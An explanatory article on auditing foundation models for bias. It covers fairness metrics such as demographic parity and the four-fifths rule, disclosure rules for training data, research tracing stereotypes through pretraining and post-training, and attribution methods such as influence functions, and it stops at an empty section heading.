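# Auditing foundation models for bias when outputs cannot be traced to training data

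## What a bias audit tries to trace

A bias audit measures how differently a system treats or portrays groups of people, so that someone can be held accountable for the difference. Researchers have developed audits for recruitment software, online search and medical diagnostics. Bias here means a systematic difference measured against a stated standard, such as that a lender should approve men and women at similar rates. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing more widely, as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence about a system or an organisation, evaluating it and reporting the result to the people concerned.

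An auditor who finds a difference usually looks for its cause. In a conventional audit, that means working backwards from the decisions to the model, and from the model to the data it learned from. Traceability is the ability to follow an output back to the training data that caused it. Auditors can often do this with small, purpose-built systems, but mostly not with the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, so it is unclear how much an audit of those models can establish.

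### Foundation models, providers and deployers

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program runs the model on each example in a collection called the training corpus, adjusting the parameters slightly each time to reduce the model's error. After training, the model runs on its parameters alone, without the corpus.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) coined the term foundation model for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Its examples include GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Most of the learning happens in pretraining, when a language model predicts a hidden word, or the next word, across an enormous body of text. Nobody has to label anything because the text itself contains the right answer. Post-training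 covers the later stages that shape the model into an assistant. Developers may train it further on a smaller set of worked examples, or have people rate its answers and adjust the parameters towards answers that rate well.

The provider is the organisation that trains and serves the model. A deployer is an organisation that uses the model to make or support decisions, such as a bank that uses it to summarise loan applications. A bias can originate with the provider and cause harm when a deployer uses the model. Bommasani and colleagues therefore distinguish intrinsic biases, which are properties of the model, from extrinsic harms, which people suffer in a particular application. An intrinsic bias can affect every application that uses the model.

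### Unequal shares and unequal portrayal

*Allocational harm* is an inequitable distribution of resources or opportunities, such as loans and jobs. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) distinguishes it from *representational harm*, the negative, stereotyped or demeaning portrayal of people because of their identity. Search engines have produced well-known examples of representational harm. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) cites research in which a search for "doctor" returned more images of men than of women, and a search for "Black girls" returned pornographic websites while one for "white girls" did not.

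Allocation is easier to audit than portrayal, because an auditor can count approvals and refusals but has no such natural unit for portrayal. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) separates what a system does with words from the effect on people, and addresses a continuing debate about what counts as a representational harm and how to measure it. A foundation model raises problems of both allocation and portrayal, because the same model can sort job applications and write children's stories.

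### A loan classifier under audit

An invented example shows how a conventional audit of allocation works. A bank has trained a small classifier on 10,000 past loans. Each record has five columns (income, existing debt, missed payments, years at the current address, years in the current job) and a label for whether the borrower repaid. The classifier has six parameters, a weight for each column and a constant. It multiplies each column by its weight, adds the results and the constant, and approves anyone whose total clears a cut-off.

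The auditor runs it on 1,000 new applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. It approves 500 of the former, or 50%, and 380 of the latter, or 38%. Two standard measures follow:

- The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two approval rates: 50 − 38 = 12 percentage points.
- The four-fifths ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher: 38 ÷ 50 = 0.76. The four-fifths rule flags anything below 0.80, so group B would have needed 400 approvals to escape the flag.

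The two measures can give different results. A 12-point gap between 98% and 86% gives a ratio of 0.88, which passes, while the same gap between 14% and 2% gives a ratio of 0.14, which fails.

The four-fifths rule is also not a strict cutoff. It comes from 1978 US guidelines on hiring and promotion, so its use in lending is a borrowed convention. Under the official text, EEOC (2024), federal agencies "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. Smaller differences may still count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if they are based on small numbers. If the auditor had tested only 50 people from each group and seen 25 and 19 approvals, the ratio would again have been 0.76, but chance alone would produce a gap of that size more than one time in five. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026)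 calls the rule the dominant US legal test for adverse impact. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) objects to equating the ratio with the legal concept, and the wording of the regulation supports this objection because it describes a rule of thumb for enforcement agencies, with exceptions in both directions.

### Outcomes against treatment

The loan classifier has no column for group membership, so two applicants with the same five entries get the same decision whichever group they belong to. An auditor who checked only whether otherwise identical people are treated differently might find nothing wrong, despite the 12-point gap in outcomes. One such check is a correspondence experiment, in which the auditor submits pairs of applications that differ only in name.

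US law has long recognised two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* is intentional discrimination, and *disparate impact* is a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others. The Supreme Court accepted liability for disparate impact in 1971, in a case against Duke Power, which required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither had much to do with job performance.

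Lawyers and regulators now openly disagree about whether an unequal outcome is by itself a wrong. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), rejects liability for outcomes alone and would treat a disparity only as a sign of likely intent. Its main argument is that fear of liability will lead employers to make decisions by race. It cites the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Supreme Court held that throwing out the results was itself disparate treatment. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *12 CFR Part 1002* notice of April 2026 announces the removal of the "effects test" from the credit rules. Consumer lawyers at NCLC reply that this contradicts fifty years of congressional, judicial and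 regulatory authority. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the Justice Department's opinion does not change the employment statute or end private and state-law claims. A ratio of 0.76 could therefore support a claim in one forum but only justify further investigation in another.

### Why the standards cannot all hold

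The disagreement would persist even if the lawyers settled theirs, because some of it comes from arithmetic. Suppose that 500 of the group A applicants and 380 of the group B applicants would repay. A flawless classifier would approve only those people, making no errors in either group, and would still score 0.76. Raising group B to 500 approvals would mean lending to 120 people who would default. Someone who defines bias as unequal error would consider this system fair, while someone who defines it as unequal outcomes would still see the gap and may add that the difference in repayment itself results from earlier unfairness, such as worse loan terms.

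Real classifiers make errors, and then further standards come into play. One is that approval should mean the same thing in each group, so that an equal share of approved applicants repay. This is closely related to *calibration*, the requirement that a given score correspond to the same chance of repayment in every group. Another standard is that errors should fall equally on each group. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that an identity ties these quantities together:

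FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who would repay. PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of approved applicants who repay, FPR (false positive rate) is the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan, and FNR (false negative rate) is the share of would-be repayers whom the bank refuses. Suppose two groups of 1,000 have base rates of 50% and 30%, and both have a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20%. In the first group, the bank approves 400 repayers and 100 of the 500 would-be defaulters, so the FPR is 20%. In the second, it approves 240 repayers and 60 of the 700 would-be defaulters, so the FPR is 8.6%. No adjustment can equalise all three rates unless the base rates match or the classifier is perfect. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) summarises the wider result: when base rates differ, no two of demographic parity, equal error rates and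 calibration can hold together, except in degenerate cases.

An operator can achieve equality on one standard by giving it up on another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a case with the same two base rates, in which lowering one group's cut-off to 0.30 brings its false positive rate to 26.9%, level with the other group's. But with separate cut-offs, two people with identical scores can receive different decisions because of their group, which the loan classifier avoided.

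This conflict drove a public argument over COMPAS, a score that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica criticised its unequal error rates for Black and white defendants. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) recounts that the maker, Northpointe, replied that calibration was the more appropriate standard and that COMPAS met it. Both claims about the numbers could be true. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that the choice of standard depends on the decision being made. It holds that equal false positive rates suit detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended, while calibration suits a clinical score that a physician compares with a single threshold. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, rejects equal false positive rates altogether as a measure of fairness.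 An auditor has to state a standard before measuring anything, and cannot use the measurement to justify that choice.

### From the gap to its cause

Suppose the bank's auditor settles on demographic parity. The classifier's score is a sum over columns, so the difference between the groups can be divided exactly among them. Group B scores 10 points lower on average, and 7 of those points come from years at the current address. The auditor then looks for the reason that column has so much weight. In the training records, short stays are associated with default largely because the sample is skewed by one branch, where a factory closure made many people move house and miss payments in the same year.

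The auditor removes that branch's records, retrains the classifier and runs it again on the same 2,000 applicants. The retrained classifier approves 49% of group A and 43% of group B, a gap of 6 points and a ratio of 0.88. Because only the data changed, the auditor can attribute about half of the original gap to the skewed records. If the gap had not changed, perhaps because years in the current job carried much the same information, the auditor would have tried that column next. The bank would also want to check that the retrained classifier still predicts repayment well.

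This worked because four links held, each of which comes under strain in a general-purpose model.

| Link | In the loan classifier | In a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Data to parameters | The auditor has all 10,000 records and can retrain in minutes. | The corpus is vast and mostly undisclosed, and retraining costs far more than an auditor can spend. |
| Parameters to outputs | Six numbers and a sum produce every score. | Billions of parameters act together, and they can give rise to emergent capabilities that nobody predicted from smaller models. |
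| Outputs to decisions | A score above the cut-off is an approval. | The output is often free text, which each deployer turns into decisions in its own way. |
| An audited system that stays the same | The bank goes on using the six numbers that the auditor tested. | The provider can alter or replace the model behind an unchanged name. |

In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues called the relationship between training data and a foundation model's intrinsic biases "unclear". They considered tracing the sources of harm vital for assigning ethical and legal responsibility. They thought the division between provider and deployer made this harder, because even if a complaint reached the deployer, there was no established way to pass it on to the provider.

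### Before and after release

The loan audit could take place at several stages. In *pre-deployment testing*, the bank runs the classifier on past or invented applications before deciding whether to release it. *Continuous monitoring* starts once the classifier is in use. The bank might recompute the four-fifths ratio every week on live applications and set an alert for when it falls below 0.80. *Post-deployment review* covers past real decisions, complaints and incidents. For example, the bank might reopen a year of refusals from one district after several applicants have complained.

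Mökander and colleagues observed in 2023 that most AI audits examined a system only once or at intervals. They argued that audits of large language models need some continuous element after release, because these models display emergent capabilities and some can keep learning from new data. They also noted that a model does not learn from the requests it receives if the provider has fixed its parameters. But its users and their requests can still change, and the provider can change the version it serves.

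Monitoring and review also depend on what the deployer can observe. The bank sees every approval and refusal, so it can track demographic parity from the first week. Error rates take longer to measure because borrowers need time to repay or default. The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

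## What the training corpus reveals about a model's bias

The bank's auditor could read all 10,000 loan records, but an auditor of a commercial foundation model usually has only a short public document in which the provider describes the corpus in general terms. A few developers release their whole corpora, and researchers have used these to test how closely a model's biases follow its data. Their results also indicate how much an auditor of a closed model would gain from seeing its full corpus.

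### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they make public. Five indicators concern the training data: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subject areas, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether the developer describes it well enough for outsiders to replicate it. A developer that satisfied all five would give an auditor most of what a corpus audit needs, but few come close, and training data was among the most opaque topics. IBM scored 95 overall, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the fall may be due to changes in the index, since the team rewrote many indicators and added new companies, but Wan and colleagues also found companies withholding information they had disclosed a year earlier.

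Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, although models already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for this summary. The notice gives copyright the most prominence, but it also mentions discrimination: companies that build on a model should be able to assess how diverse its data are and take mitigating measures where appropriate.

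The European Commission's form for summarizing training data gives auditors little information about a corpus. For text, the provider ticks one of three boxes for size: less than 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, which is a ten-thousandfold range, or more than 10 trillion. The provider must name the large public datasets it used and list the top 10% of the web domains it crawled, ranked by amount of content. It does not have to give the proportions of its sources, so a corpus with 1% forum posts and another with 40% could produce the same summary. It describes the demographic characteristics of the whole corpus only where the information is "readily available", relevant and practicable to give. The Commission defends these limits as a balance between transparency and trade secrets. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, from the think tank Open Future,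 objects that the Commission settled for approximate ranges instead of the exact figures for size and composition that Open Future had proposed.

The list of domains could still be valuable, because an auditor could visit the sites, sample their pages and examine how the text describes different groups. But when the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin examined the summaries available when enforcement began in August 2026, it found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which of its dated versions. Google had published one document for a whole family of models, despite significant differences in how it trained them.

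More summaries have appeared since, and by early December 2026 AIAL's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none, including IBM's recent Granite models, even though IBM scored 95 on the transparency index. AIAL grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, received an A and an A+.

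*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) argues that if small teams can produce a good summary of their training data, well-funded laboratories can too. That is a fair point about effort, but the incentives differ. An open project has already released its data, while a commercial provider's summary may give evidence to copyright holders who are suing it.

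California has had a similar law since January 2026, which requires a "high-level summary". xAI is challenging it, arguing that it forces companies to disclose trade secrets. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes OpenAI's statement under this law, which lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. Anthropic's account of its data in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* is similar, and mentions a web crawler, labelling services and paid contractors, users who have opted in, and data the company generated itself.

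A provider's list of training sources confirms that a model was trained on the public web, which auditors already know. Orr notes that such lists offer no way to compare how a dataset might affect different populations, and argues that a longer list would not solve the problem because it would still leave out why each source was included. For example, a crawler's method for choosing its next page can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions, but providers do not disclose this method.

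### Counting words in an open corpus

An auditor can start by counting how often an open corpus mentions each group. A large imbalance suggests that the model had little text to learn from about some groups. But counts don't show how the text portrays people, and they are unreliable for ambiguous words such as "black", which refers to a colour far more often than to a person.

A more informative measure is *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

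PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

P(u) and P(v) are the probabilities of each word occurring in the corpus, and P(u, v) is the probability of the two occurring together. Written with counts, the formula becomes log₂ [c(u, v) × M / (c(u) × c(v))], where M is the number of words in the corpus and c is the number of occurrences of the word or pair.

For example, the sentence "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" can be compared with the same sentence with "diligent" instead of "lazy". In a hypothetical corpus of 100 million words, "Italy" appears 10,000 times, and two words count as appearing together if they are within 40 words of each other.

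| | "lazy" | "diligent" |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences in the corpus | 2,000 | 500 |
| Occurrences of "Italy" with the word nearby | 32 | 4 |
| PMI with "Italy" | log₂ 160 = 7.32 | log₂ 80 = 6.32 |

"Lazy" appears near "Italy" eight times as often as "diligent" does, but it is also four times as common in general. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. The PMI with "Italy" is 1 higher for "lazy" than for "diligent", and each unit represents a doubling, so the corpus links Italy with laziness twice as strongly as with diligence. The separate values mean less than the difference, because a window of 80 words gives even unrelated words many chances to appear together. In this corpus, an unrelated pair would score about 6.3, which is also the score for "diligent".

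PMI is unreliable when counts are small. Researchers often add 1 to each count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero when a pair never occurs. In this example, that would cut the difference from 1 to 0.72, and a handful of extra pages about diligent Italians could erase it. PMI also does not account for meaning, so a page that debunks a stereotype counts the same as one that repeats it, because both contain the two words. It also cannot detect a preference that a model picks up from data that never mention it, as happens in subliminal learning.

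### When bias appears during training

Associations in a corpus matter to an auditor only if models learn them. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on more than 780 checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Most came from two open model families: OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion parameters), from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. The study also covers ten training runs that differ only in their random seed and 25 that differ in their data.

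Yahia and colleagues measured bias with two collections of paired sentences like the one about Italy. They used 1,677 pairs from the revised English version of CrowS-Pairs, covering ten types of bias, and 2,106 pairs from StereoSet, covering four. For each pair, they computed the probability that the model assigns to each sentence, adjusted for length. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence is more probable, so 50% would mean no overall preference. The test works on a half-trained model because the model doesn't have to generate any text. They also tried BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions, but early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer or favoured a particular answer letter whatever the question.

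Bias appeared early in the smallest OLMo 2 model, whose bias score rose most sharply within the first 130,000 steps, or 6.82% of pretraining, and then levelled off. In a separate run with checkpoints every 1,000 steps, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46.1% before training to 57.7% at step 20,000, and the score for socioeconomic stereotypes rose from 47.4% to 71.1%.

The same run shows a weakness in the test. On pairs about religion, the untrained model scored 20.7%. It had learned nothing about any religion, so that figure must come from how the test scores those sentences. By step 20,000 the religion score had doubled to 41.4%. Training had pushed the model towards religious stereotypes, but an auditor who looked only at the later score would conclude that the model leans against them.

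Yahia and colleagues think models learn stereotypes the same way they learn everything else about language, by absorbing which words go together. One piece of evidence is that, across checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, the CrowS-Pairs score rose with the model's skill at predicting the last word of a passage, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.96. This is weak evidence, because any two quantities that climb early in training and then flatten will correlate.

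A comparison with the corpus itself is more convincing. For each pair of sentences, the researchers calculated the PMI difference from a large sample of the model's own pretraining data. They then asked whether the pairs with the strongest stereotyped associations in the corpus were also the pairs in which the model most favoured the stereotype. The calculation has three steps:

1. Rank all the pairs by PMI difference, and rank them again by the strength of the model's preference.
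2. Use regression to remove the part of each ranking that word frequency and sentence length can predict.
3. Correlate what remains of the two rankings.

There was no positive correlation before training. From step 2,000, the correlation was consistently positive and statistically significant in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, on both sets of sentences. In OLMo 2, it then stayed fairly stable through the rest of training. In both finished base models, it was positive for most types of bias.

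The corpus therefore predicts which stereotypes the model is more likely to favour, but this does not show that the co-occurrences caused the preferences. A model may prefer "full of lazy people" because "lazy people" is a common phrase, whichever country the sentence names, and the controls cover the frequency of single words but not of phrases. A ranking also omits the strength of the preferences, so it could stay the same if every preference became twice as strong.

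### Changing the seed and changing the data

In the before-and-after comparison, the loan auditor assumed that retraining on the same data would give the same result, which is not true of a foundation model. A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the model's initial parameters and the order of the training data. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, trained on the same corpus with the same settings but different seeds.

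The ten models' overall CrowS-Pairs scores fell within 3.94 points of each other, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.44 points. Only 72 pairs test that type of bias, so the spread amounts to a difference of 14 pairs, and a larger test might have shown a smaller spread. Even so, an auditor with perfect knowledge of the corpus could not have predicted which model would come out worst. A developer also could not fix the problem by choosing a lucky seed, because the seeds that gave scores closest to 50% on one set of sentences did not do so on the other.

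The researchers then held the training method constant and varied the data, using 25 existing models with about a billion parameters each. Some of these models were trained on mixtures of two open corpora, Dolma 1.7 and DCLM-Baseline, in different proportions. If bias came from the data in a simple way, a model trained on a mixture should have a bias score between those of the models trained on each corpus alone.

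| Share of DCLM-Baseline | StereoSet bias score |
|---|---|
| 0% (Dolma 1.7 only) | 60.97% |
| 25% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 61.92% |

The 75% mixture scores higher than either corpus alone, whereas linear interpolation between the two would predict 61.68%. Some of the difference may be chance, because the comparison uses one seed per recipe, and StereoSet scores for the smaller Pythia models had a standard deviation of 0.84 points across seeds. Either way, an auditor could not have worked out the mixture's score from the two corpora.

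The effect of filtering on bias was no easier to predict. Developers commonly use a classifier to score documents for quality and keep only the highest-scoring ones. Keeping the top 10% of one web corpus, Falcon+CC, raised the resulting model's CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points, but the same filter on DCLM-Baseline lowered the score by 1.85 points. StereoSet scores rose in both cases, by 2 points for Falcon+CC and 1 point for DCLM-Baseline. Knowing that a provider filtered its data therefore gives an auditor almost no indication of whether the filtering increased or reduced the model's bias.

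Other recipes each leave out one source. Without Reddit, the gender score moved closer to 50% on both tests, which fits the common suspicion that forum posts contain sexist associations. But the race score rose on one test and fell on the other. Without FLAN, a collection of worked examples of language tasks, the overall CrowS-Pairs score fell while the score for physical appearance rose. Every removal raised the physical appearance score, even though some of the removed sources had little in common. That score also varied widely between seeds, so its increases are weak evidence about the effect of any one source.

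Retraining a model without a source is the most direct way to test whether that source affects the model's bias. To separate the source's effect from chance, an auditor would need several full training runs, with different random seeds, on each version of the corpus. Methods such as influence functions try to estimate the effect of particular documents without retraining.

### What survives post-training

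The models behind ChatGPT and Claude have gone through post-training. If post-training could replace the biases from pretraining with others, the pretraining corpus would be a poor guide to the finished model's biases.

Yahia and colleagues compared the internal workings of base models and their post-trained versions in three families, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, at 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They used a technique called *activation patching*, in three runs. The first run processes a sentence normally and records the model's internal activity. The second adds random noise to the word that identifies the group, such as "Italy", which weakens the model's preference for the stereotype. The third keeps the noise but restores the original activity at one point in the network. The researchers then calculate how much of the preference returns:

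Share recovered = (restored − noisy) / (normal − noisy)

If the preference measures 0.20 normally, 0.05 with noise and 0.17 after the repair, then the repair restores 0.12 of the 0.15 lost, or 80%, so that point in the network carries much of the bias. Repeating the process for every layer and word position maps where the preference comes from.

The maps looked much the same before and after post-training. The researchers also transplanted activity from each base model into its post-trained version, and vice versa. The transplanted activity restored the preference about as well as the model's own activity did. Post-training changed the strength of the preferences modestly and in no consistent direction. The preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, and shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

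Yahia and colleagues conclude from this that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. They examined ordinary released assistants and did not test post-training designed to remove these particular stereotypes. They also measured which sentence the model assigns a higher probability, whereas post-training mainly changes how a model responds to people. An assistant could keep its old preference between two sentences about Italians and still decline to call Italians lazy when a user asks.

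Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether a model's biases come from pretraining or from instruction tuning, using a method they call *cross-tuning*. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of instructions and answers, Tulu-2 and Flan, which developers had used to turn those models into assistants. They trained each model on each set and repeated the process with three seeds. Two models trained on the same set should end up with similar biases if the biases come from the instructions, while each model should keep its own pattern on either set if they come from pretraining.

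The researchers tested 32 *cognitive biases*, systematic departures from rational choice that psychologists first described in humans. An example is the framing effect, in which someone prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equivalent. Only a few of the 32, such as stereotyping and in-group bias, concern social groups. For most of the tests, the researchers asked the same question in a neutral form and in a form designed to trigger the bias, then scored the difference between the answers on a scale from −1 to 1.

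Each model thus has a profile of 32 scores. To see which profiles resemble each other, Itzhak and colleagues used the silhouette score, which measures how well a grouping separates the profiles and has a maximum of 1. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104. Grouping by instruction set gave 0.028, not much better than the 0.014 for random groups. On two biases, the original assistants had scores of opposite sign, and these also tended to follow the pretrained model. Most models built on OLMo stayed negative, and most built on T5 stayed positive. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on the same two instruction sets also grouped by pretrained model.

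A silhouette score of 0.104 is low in absolute terms, so the clusters are loose and overlap considerably. When the researchers used the individual test scenarios instead of one average per bias, the instruction set also had a statistically significant effect, with a score of 0.034 against 0.066 for pretraining. To save computing power, they trained only a small set of added parameters and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Both shortcuts could have weakened the influence of the instructions, although the Llama 2 and Mistral models had received full training.

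A bigger difficulty for an auditor is that the experiment swaps whole pretrained models. OLMo-7B and T5-11B differ in architecture and size as well as in their corpora. The result suggests that a model's pattern of biases mostly originates in pretraining, but it does not separate the effect of the pretraining data from the effects of the model's other features.

### From a corpus to a particular model

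Suppose a bank wants to use a model to summarise loan applications, and the provider gives the bank's auditor the complete training corpus. The auditor finds that the corpus links one nationality with dishonesty far more strongly than it does others. The evidence from OLMo 2 and Pythia gives good reason to expect that the model has some trace of that association and that ordinary post-training has not removed it. The auditor should test for it, and can use the corpus to decide which other associations to test first.

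An auditor cannot tell from the corpus how strong a model's bias is. Ten models trained on the same corpus with the same settings gave noticeably different answers for one type of stereotype, and the effect of adding or filtering data depended on what else the corpus contained. For the same reason, a provider cannot show that its model is unbiased by showing that its corpus is balanced. The strength of a model's bias has to be measured on the model itself.

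It is also uncertain how far these results apply to the models that banks use. The seed comparison used models with 410 million parameters, the data recipes were tested on models with about a billion, and the largest model in either study had 13 billion. Leading commercial models are much larger and go through more elaborate post-training. Chance might matter less at that scale, but finding out would require training such a model several times.

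The form of the test also matters. Even a strong preference for one sentence over another does not translate into a number of refused loans, because refusals also depend on the wording of the bank's instructions, the summary the model writes and the loan officer who reads it.

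## Attributing a biased output to training documents

Suppose the bank's auditor has found that the model links one nationality with dishonesty and wants to know which documents in the corpus are responsible. Training data attribution methods estimate which training examples influenced an output. Most start from the counterfactual question of how the output would change if a given document had been absent.

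### Removing a document and retraining

Retraining without the document would answer the question directly, as it did for the branch's records in the loan audit. That took only minutes.

Retraining even a very small language model takes far longer. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for the sentences from which models learn grammatical rules, and used retraining only to check their results. They trained 270 models of 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, leaving out different groups of sentences. The study took about 5,700 hours on graphics processors (GPUs). A typical run took 23 hours, so leaving out each sentence in turn would have taken about 56 million hours.

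Random variation between training runs would also obscure the answer. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated the same stretch of training from the same starting point, with the same data in the same order, but got different results. They attribute this to how training splits the work across GPUs. One document among billions would probably change a model by less than the difference between such runs.

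### Influence functions step by step

Influence functions estimate the result of retraining from a single trained model. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. The calculation has five steps:

1. Express the output as a number, f. For a stereotype, f could be the log-probability of "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" minus that of the same sentence with "diligent".
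2. Calculate the gradient for the output, q. It has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which f rises as that parameter increases.
3. Calculate the gradient for the document, g. Its entries give the rate at which the model's error on that document rises. Training on the document pushes the parameters in the opposite direction to g, so removing it lets them move back.
4. Estimate how far they would move. The Hessian, H, is a table of curvatures that describes how sharply the average error over the whole corpus rises as the parameters leave their trained values. Multiplying g by the inverse of H gives a small movement where the error rises steeply and a large one where it rises gently.
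5. Combine this movement with q to find the change in f.

For a corpus of N documents, the formula is:

change in f after removing the document ≈ (1/N) × qᵀ H⁻¹ g

The raised T means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a model has two parameters and 1,000 training documents. The gradient for the output is q = (2, 1). The curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, with no interaction between them, so H⁻¹ multiplies the first entry of g by 0.25 and the second by 2.

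| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Document gradient, g | (−4, −1) | (−1, −3) |
| Score without the Hessian, qᵀg | −9 | −5 |
| Movement before dividing by N, H⁻¹g | (−1, −2) | (−0.25, −6) |
| Score with the Hessian, qᵀH⁻¹g | −4 | −6.5 |
| Predicted change in f | −0.0040 | −0.0065 |

Removing either document would lower f, so both support the stereotype. By gradients alone, A has nearly twice the influence of B, but B has more influence once the Hessian is included. This is because A mainly affects the first parameter, which the rest of the corpus fixes so tightly that removing A would hardly move it.

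Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, used this approach to trace gender bias. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and they measured bias by comparing how close words such as "algebra" and "poetry" were to male and female words. They estimated how this measure would change if each document were removed from two corpora, Simple English Wikipedia and twenty years of the *New York Times*, and found the estimates extremely accurate. But the problem is unusually easy for word embeddings because each word has its own parameters. With some simplification, the Hessian splits into small blocks, and the auditor needs only the blocks for the words in the test.

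### The approximations that large models force

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 64 quintillion entries, so it is too large to store or invert. The simplest approximation leaves it out, as in the third row of the table. Others keep only blocks of it, or build each block from two much smaller matrices, as K-FAC does.

The gradients are also too large to store in full. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024) used random projection to compress each one to 65,536 numbers, and the index for 365 million passages still took up 87 terabytes. The paper also scaled every gradient to the same magnitude, because long, irrelevant passages otherwise dominated the results. This scaling can favour very short passages instead. When *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) searched for the sources of facts,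 22% of the top results were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

A more basic difficulty is that the formula assumes training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped error surface. Neural networks rarely have such a surface, and their training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. Dai and colleagues therefore interpret a score as the trained model's response to giving a sentence slightly more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of what would happen if the model were retrained without that sentence.

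### Matching the text instead

Searching the corpus for the model's own words takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for the OLMo models. For the largest model, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. It takes about 4.5 seconds for a response of about 450 tokens.

The system is fast because it sorts the corpus in advance. Its index lists every position in the corpus, ordered alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the system can look up a phrase the way a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest exact match starting at each point in the response, keeps the matches with the rarest combinations of words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how relevant their vocabulary is to the whole conversation.

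An exact match shows that the corpus contains the phrase, but not that the model would have written anything different without the matching documents. Liu and colleagues warn against treating those documents as causes of the output. A common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and the model could have produced it even if any one of them had been missing.

Matching can also miss documents that influenced the output. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming the variables in a piece of code breaks the long matches into short ones that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first. Paraphrasing a stereotype would cause the same problem. The matches may also fall outside the decision being audited. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's moral judgements and found 86% of the matching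 tokens in its intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in the decision itself. Decisions are short, which must account for some of this difference, but a one-word refusal will always give a text search little to match.

### Influential documents and relevant ones

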